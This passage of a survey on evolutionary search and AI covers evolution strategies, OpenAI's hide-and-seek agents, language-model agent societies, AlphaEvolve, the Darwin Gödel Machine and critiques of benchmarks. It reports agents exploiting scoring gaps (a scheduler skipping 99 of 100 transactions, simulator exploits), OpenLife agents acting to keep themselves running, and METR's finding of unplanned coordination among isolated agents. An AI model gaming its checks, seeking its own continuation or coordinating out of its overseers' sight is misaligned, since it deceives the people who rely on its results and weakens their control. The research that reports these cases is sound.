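The argument about efficiency is weaker. A machine that solved new problems of every kind would have general problem-solving ability even if it needed a trillion parameters. Krakauer and colleagues also say that nobody has shown a language model reorganising itself in response to an instruction, as a person can. But GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could already pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Some researchers think this in-context learning accounts for many of the other emergent abilities. If so, scale has produced something like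 the learned learning algorithm that Clune wants, though from human text.

### Training a large network by evolution

Evolution can also train neural networks directly, without gradient descent. The best-known approach, evolution strategies, goes back to Rechenberg's work on airfoils. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) revived it in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. The program makes many random variations of one network, scores them all, and moves the network towards the variations that scored well:

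$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all the network's parameters at generation $t$, and $F$ is the score. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. There are $n$ variations, $\sigma$ sets how large they are, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

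For example, suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and its score is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. The search is at θ = 1, with σ = 0.1. If the two random numbers are +1 and −1, the variants are 1.1 and 0.9, and they score −3.61 and −4.41. The sum is −3.61 × 1 + (−4.41) × (−1) = 0.8. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 4, which is exactly the slope of the score at θ = 1. With η = 0.1, the parameter moves to 1.4.

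Evolution strategies suit parallel machines because the processors exchange very little data. Every processor can regenerate the others' random numbers from their seeds, so each sends only its score, though the generations still have to run one after another. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on 18. On Atari video games, an hour of training on 720 cores gave results roughly comparable to a day with a standard gradient method. Evolution strategies did better on 23 of the 51 games and worse on 28, and needed three to ten times as much play.

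### The problem of too many parameters

The weakness of evolution strategies is that each variant returns a single number, which has to guide every parameter at once. If the score changes in proportion to the parameters, and the program subtracts the unmodified network's score from each variant's, the average error is easy to calculate:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{g} - g \rVert^{2}}{\lVert g \rVert^{2}} = \frac{d+1}{n}$$

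With two parameters and 30 variants, the squared error in the estimated gradient (the direction of improvement) is a tenth of the true gradient's squared length. With a billion parameters and 30 variants, it is about 33 million times that squared length, so the estimate is almost pure noise. Reducing the ratio to 1 would take a billion variants per generation. Gradient descent calculates the slope for every parameter with about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

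Salimans and colleagues replied that the difficulty depends on how many directions in parameter space affect the score, not on the total number of parameters. Noise in the other directions does no harm. If only 100 of the billion directions affect the score, 30 variants may be enough to make progress.

Recent work on language models supports this. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 variants per generation. On a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, this outperformed standard reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the computing resources needed for the variations by building each one from two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this can cut the random numbers needed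 from 16.8 million to 8,192. They ran populations of up to 262,144 variants and trained a small language model from scratch without gradients.

The success with 30 variants depends heavily on earlier training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made random changes to the weights of trained language models and kept the versions that did best on a task. In large, well-trained models, many nearby versions did better than the original, while in small models such versions were very rare. Evolution can improve a large model quickly because gradient descent has already brought its weights near many good solutions, which is the kind of favourable starting point that Chatterjee and colleagues found a search needs.

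Changes to a model's weights that don't matter for one task may still matter for another. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues report that models trained with evolution strategies came close to those trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning, but lost much more of their earlier ability. Their weights also changed far more, and the changes were more spread out. One would expect this if noise builds up wherever the current score doesn't penalise it.

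None of these experiments produced a capable language model from random weights by evolution alone. They show that evolution can tune a very large network, which is much easier than evolving the abilities the network already has.

### Hide-and-seek

New abilities may also come from interaction between agents. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested this at OpenAI in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers had to stay still at the start, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise. The seekers were scored the opposite way, and neither team got points for using objects.

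The agents learned by reinforcement learning and not by evolution, but their contest resembles the one between Hillis's sorting networks and parasites. It went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls of the shelters.
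4. About 10 million games later, the hiders locked the ramps far away before building their shelters.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

Reaching the fourth stage required large-scale training. With the standard settings, it took about 132 million games, or 31.7 billion simulated steps, and 34 hours. Training never reached that stage when the experimenters used a quarter as much experience or less for each update of the network.

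The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box riding was possible only because the simulator let agents move a box they were standing on, so it was an exploit like those of Sims's creatures. In other versions of the game, hiders pushed ramps through the outer walls to get rid of them, and seekers used a ramp against a wall to launch themselves into the air. When nothing penalised leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and kept running.

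Shelter building is a better candidate for an unforeseen capability, because the agents were rewarded only for who could see whom. But the designers had given the agents boxes they could move and lock, and hoped to see tool use. The sequence of strategies was more surprising than the agents' use of the objects.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the skills transferred. They retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks, two about memory and counting and three about handling objects, such as locking boxes in a particular order or building a shelter around a cylinder. They compared these agents with untrained agents and with agents that had previously been rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and reached higher final scores on three of the five tasks, though mostly by small margins. They had no clear advantage on the shelter task, which seems closest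 to what they had practised.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving objects, but not the skills themselves. By Chollet's standard this is disappointing, because hundreds of millions of games produced impressive skill at hide-and-seek but only slightly faster learning of other tasks.

### Societies of language models

Agents built on language models start with far more general ability, so their populations can produce more varied behaviour. That starting ability also makes it harder to tell whether the population invented any of the behaviour.

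In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents at random for a game that rewarded them for choosing the same name for something. Each agent could see only its own recent games, and its instructions did not mention a larger population. Nevertheless, groups of 24 or more usually settled on one name without a leader. A committed minority could later replace that name with another, but the size of the minority needed varied greatly between models.

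Populations of agents could also develop a bias, choosing one of two names much more often than the other, even when single agents showed no preference at the start. Someone who had tested only the agents' first choices would not have predicted this. It is a good example of weak emergence, though the cause may be small differences in how the underlying model responds to particular histories of play.

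In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg objected that the naming game is well known in the research literature. They showed that the models could recognise the game's structure and say how it usually ends, so the agents may have been reproducing a familiar result. Ashery and colleagues replied that contamination is a real concern but doesn't explain why populations of different models behave differently. Their reply seems right about the bias, which depended on the model and the names. It is less persuasive about how the agents reached a convention, because much simpler simulated agents with no knowledge of language also reach agreement in this game.

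*TerraLingua* (2026) gives language-model agents much more freedom. They live on a grid, need energy to survive, have limited lifespans, and can communicate and reproduce. They can also write texts, called artifacts, that outlast them and that other agents can read and change. The models' weights are fixed, so any growth in complexity must come from what the agents add to their surroundings. The experimenters report cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and families of artifacts in which later ones build on earlier ones.

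The songs in Hillis's parable also outlived the apes that sang them and built on one another. But Hillis's apes started with nothing, whereas *TerraLingua* acknowledges that its agents start with broad knowledge of language, social life and culture. The text used to train such models contains many descriptions of norms and governments. A language model also did most of the interpretation of the records, and it may have been biased toward finding human institutions in them. The lasting artifacts probably affected how the society developed, but the kinds of institution that arose are poor evidence of invention.

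In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six agents on the real internet for about twelve weeks. Each had a memory, online accounts and a monthly budget, and running out of money counted as death. At first, one agent spent most of its daily budget on being woken every five minutes. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it chose the name "sami" and rewrote its description of itself as a message to the self that would wake next. The agents also gave up mass posting when it drew little response, and had a first small success at earning money from outside.

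This behaviour came partly from the set-up. Masumori and colleagues had removed or reversed default instructions that discouraged the agents from trying to preserve themselves. They also repaired failures and added features during the experiment, and the agents could find out that they were in an artificial-life project. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment, and point out that the base model already contains vast knowledge about how to behave.

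*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports unplanned coordination among agents that were meant to be isolated. So designers can fail to foresee what a population of agents will do, even if each kind of behaviour is familiar from human life.

A better test of invention would give a population of agents a problem whose solution doesn't appear in their training text, for example in an artificial world with unfamiliar physical laws. The control would be a single agent with the same total computing power and a private notebook. If the population kept finding useful methods that the single agent could not, and newcomers could use those methods on further problems, then interaction between the agents would have added something beyond computing power and note-keeping.

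## Evolution with language models proposing the changes

Researchers can also use a language model, without changing its weights, to write the mutations for an ordinary evolutionary search over programs. This method, language-model-driven evolution, has produced dozens of new mathematical constructions since 2023. It has also started an argument about whether to credit evolution or what the model learned from human text.

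### How the loop works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user has to supply a first program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores programs automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from a store of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
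2. It builds a prompt from their code, their scores and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent, in the form of passages to find and new text to put in their place.
4. The system runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the store if it does well enough.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve keeps its store varied with islands or a MAP-Elites grid, as older evolutionary searches do.

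The third step is new. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, a language model adds a setting, `weight_decay=1e-4`, to a line of code that trains an image classifier. A mutation that typed seventeen random characters would produce this text about once in 4 × 10^33 attempts. Genetic programming does much better because it swaps whole instructions instead of characters, but it still combines them blindly. A language model was trained on many other programs that use this setting and can add it in a single change, so the search can reach programs that blind mutation would almost never find.

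Including the code in the prompt also helps because a score conveys little on its own, and the model can read the code to work out a likely reason for a poor result. Generating each variant takes far more computation than a random mutation, but the search needs so few variants that Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on scoring a single program.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

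Joel Lehman and others had used a code-writing model as a mutation operator by 2022, but the present systems descend from FunSearch, which DeepMind published in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. There are 3^8, or 6,561, lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three of these lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

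To find large cap sets, FunSearch evolved a short function that gave each list a priority. A fixed program, written by people, then added lists in order of priority and skipped any that would complete a line. Each function's score was the size of the finished set. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, where the previous record was 496. Nobody knows how large cap sets can get in general, so *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) overstates the result when it says that this solved the cap set problem.

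FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of suggestions from a small model, and didn't benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of suggestions, and improves with better models. This is an early hint that the model's knowledge matters a great deal, since a stronger model made most of the search unnecessary.

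Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. In eleven dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Google also used it to schedule work in its data centres and to simplify a circuit in one of its chips. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

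### The matrix-multiplication claim

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method with 48, for matrices of complex numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) says that evolving this program took 15 mutations. Novikov and colleagues call the result the first improvement on Strassen "in this setting" for 56 years.

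The last qualification matters. In *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the forum of the Julia programming language, one participant calculates that the new method saves about 2 percent of the multiplications and asks whether something better was already known for real numbers. It was. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a method that uses this identity:

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2$$

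The $a$'s come from a row of the first matrix and the $b$'s from a column of the second. Each of the sixteen entries in the product is a sum of four terms like $a_1b_1$, so it needs two of the products in brackets, which makes 32 in all. Products like $a_1a_2$ depend only on the row, and products like $b_1b_2$ only on the column, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them. There are eight of each, which brings the total to 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced it to 46.

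But the identity assumes that $b_2a_2$ equals $a_2b_2$, which is true of numbers but not generally of matrices. So Winograd's and Waksman's methods don't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods do, which makes them useful for large matrices. DeepMind's claim is therefore correct for methods that work on blocks, but AlphaEvolve was not the first to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic derived a version of AlphaEvolve's method that needs no complex numbers.

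### Mathematical results of 2026

The method no longer requires a large company's resources. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used another open-source system, OpenEvolve, on the problem of placing as many ones as possible in a grid so that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine of their crossings.

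The search placed 116 ones in an 11 by 21 grid. Other mathematicians had already proved that nobody could place more, so this settled the exact value. Bhan and colleagues settled two other sizes in the same way, and each size cost less than $30. They also found lower bounds for 41 more sizes, but these are harder to assess because nobody seems to have published explicit lower bounds for them before. The search reached the best possible value on only four of seven sizes with known answers.

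Bhan and colleagues also report that DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve the lower bounds on seven Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before a certain pattern has to appear in it. The method suits all these problems because a computer can check a proposed answer quickly and completely.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tools, such as a text editor, and feeds back the results. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), from a group that includes Clune, describes a system that evolves this surrounding program. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change is an improvement. Such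 proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model's weights stayed the same throughout, but the agents acquired more precise editing tools, for example, and started to make several attempts at a problem and choose between them.

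The experimenters ran two controls. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improvements in the agents could not lead to better modifications. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest agent. Both did clearly worse than the full system. The archive seems to have helped as a MAP-Elites grid does, by preserving stepping stones. The best agents kept much of their advantage when the experimenters switched to a different language model.

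The benchmark has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit which found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in the standard version, SWE-bench Verified. Of 138 audited problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. In *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI also rates the benchmark as flawed. Neither fault easily explains a rise from 20 to 50 percent, since the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests. But the evolved agents may have become better at getting the model to reproduce memorized fixes, and the benchmark can't distinguish this from better programming.

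*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants do, because an agent with a mediocre score may still produce good ones. Live-SWE-Agent makes itself new tools while working on a problem. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and calls such systems "fully open-ended". That label is premature because, under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, an open-ended system has to keep surprising its observers, and gains in several domains don't show that it will.

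### Searching without selection

If selection is responsible for these discoveries, a search without it should do much worse. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two simple methods, neither of which favors high-scoring programs as parents. Independent sampling asks the model for many programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors.

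The main opponent was ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, where Gideoni did part of the work and Risi is a researcher. Every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and had $20 to spend on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These are four of the nine:

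| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| An uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

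The models' training data ended several months before AlphaEvolve appeared, so they could not have memorised its answers. But Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem. The third row also shows that cheap sampling does not always reproduce AlphaEvolve's results. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge to start from. Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

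How people set up a problem mattered more than which search method they used. On the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the previous best value of 0.3523 by 0.0002. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. With it, ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs, compared with one of three with a minimal prompt.

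Two other papers also suggest that success depends partly on human work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. Gideoni and colleagues cite its observation that a good formulation, or mentioning a relevant theorem, can decide whether the search succeeds. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts worked for many months to learn which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

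### Mutations that go round in circles

A language model's knowledge can also narrow the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) started with a program that steered an agent around a grid and had a model mutate it 300 times in a row. They accepted every valid result, so any loss of variety had to come from the model, not from selection. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard to the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing" have the same structure and differ only in their details.

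They ran 150 of these chains, with 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs. In 87 percent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures in 300 steps, so over 93 percent of the steps returned to a structure already visited. The median chain produced about 10. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, averaged 143.

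The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, averaging 140 when it asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when it asked for "a small mutation". This weakens the case against the models in the comparison with random mutation, since a model asked for small changes should make small changes. The number also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes produced only one structure, while GPT-5 mini with reasoning produced as many as 225, although Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once. They also did not measure whether any of the programs were good, and much of the variety from random mutation may be worthless.

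Real searches show a similar tendency even with selection. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of four systems, each with 100 rounds of mutation. About 30 percent of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The models most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's overall design were more likely to raise its score.

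Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numbers with a standard optimiser, which had only 24 tries. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. So ordinary tuning often improved the programs at least as much as the later rounds of evolution did.

The winning programs also had short lineages, with a median of only four to six changes between the first program and the best. In the Avida experiment, the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced took 111 steps to evolve the logic function EQU. The difference shows how much a single informed change can achieve, but also that little cumulative evolution took place.

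One remedy is to keep track of ideas as well as code. In *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model describes its strategy in words before it writes any code. The system groups programs by strategy, so it can detect when a strategy has stopped improving and can keep a promising idea whose first version scored badly. Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 20.6 percent on four computer engineering tasks. Later research showed that the scoring functions for two of those tasks accept programs that skip most of the work, so the figure needs checking.

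### Budgets and exploited scores

That research began as a study of how to compare such systems fairly. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 independent runs (seeds) of 200 iterations for each pairing of system and task. Most papers report one to three runs.

The ranking of the three systems depended on how many runs each was given. On a task about sending data cheaply between data centres, EvoX came last when each system had one run, but first when each had 40 runs and kept the best result. More iterations within a run didn't always help. On a scheduling task, AdaEvolve did best with about 40 iterations per run, and the other 160 added nothing.

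AdaEvolve's best program on that task got its score by exploiting a gap in the scoring function. The programs had to order 100 database transactions to finish as early as possible, for each of three workloads. The scoring function checked that the schedule contained no repeats, but not that it was complete. The program scheduled one transaction per workload, skipped the other 99, and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. This is the same kind of failure as the sorting program that returned an empty list. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the gap, so someone who made a single run would probably have missed it.

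In October 2026 the same group objected to the usual unit of comparison. Researchers typically give each method the same number of attempts, but Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and a fresh request doesn't. One evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with GPT-5 mini, about six times as many as an independent sample. They therefore gave both sides the same number of tokens and removed the programs that cheated:

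| Model | Task | Lead of evolution over independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Heilbronn triangles | 23 to 28% |
| GPT-5 mini | The other four tasks | −1 to 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heilbronn triangles | 17 to 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Circle packing | 1 to 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Data transfer | 53 to 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two other engineering tasks | 6 to 25% |

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how the computing budget is measured, but their figures only partly support this. With GPT-5 mini, counting tokens instead of attempts lowered evolution's average lead only from 9 to 7 percent. Removing the cheating programs had a much larger effect, cutting AdaEvolve's score on the scheduling task from about five times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution kept a substantial lead.

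Percentages can also understate what evolution adds, because near the limit of what is possible, a method that is 1 percent better may be the only one that finds anything new. AlphaEvolve's record of 593 spheres was a discovery, even though it beat the old record by less than 0.2 percent.

### Evolution or learned knowledge

One reading of these results is that evolutionary search works but needed better mutations, which language models supply. The controls for the Darwin Gödel Machine support this reading, as does the lead on Heilbronn triangles, where the task is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good arrangement keeps producing improvements there, whereas on their other tasks a fresh attempt is often nearly as good. Novikov and colleagues also found, on two tasks, that AlphaEvolve did worse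 when it always modified the first program instead of evolved ones.

The other reading is that the success comes from the model's knowledge, and evolution merely organises the requests. This explains why sampling without selection does so well, and why better models improve AlphaEvolve. It seems closer to the truth for most of the problems tested so far. But none of the comparisons by Gideoni, Pelleriti or Oved and their colleagues tested classical mutation on the same problems with the same budget, so they can't show how much of the success requires a language model.

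If the method's success depends mainly on the model's knowledge, the search should do best close to what people already know. It would be unlikely to find anything like Thompson's circuit, which works in a way that no engineer would have written down. The repetitive mutations that Gurkan and colleagues observed are consistent with this. However, reasoning models produced more varied results, which suggests that this limit on the search is not fixed.

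The mathematical results are among the best examples of unforeseen solutions produced by an evolutionary method. Anyone can check that a cap set of 512 lists contains no line, so readers don't have to trust an experimenter's report of surprise.

The evidence for unforeseen capabilities is much weaker. Matej Balog, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, says in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the team was surprised when it outdid AlphaTensor, DeepMind's specialised system for matrix multiplication. But the team had set it the task of finding matrix multiplication methods, so the surprise was how well it did. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents are slightly stronger evidence, because their improvements carried over to models they had not evolved with. These were still improvements at programming, though, which the system rewarded.

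None of these systems has evolved an unforeseen form of intelligence. Their general ability comes from a language model that learned by gradient descent from human writing, which fits Hillis's expectation that an artificial mind would need human knowledge. Evolution has so far changed the programs that such a model writes and the tools around it, but hardly the model itself. The closest exception is that AlphaEvolve improved a piece of code used to train Gemini, the model that writes AlphaEvolve's mutations. The improvement shortened training by about 1 percent but didn't change what the next model learned.
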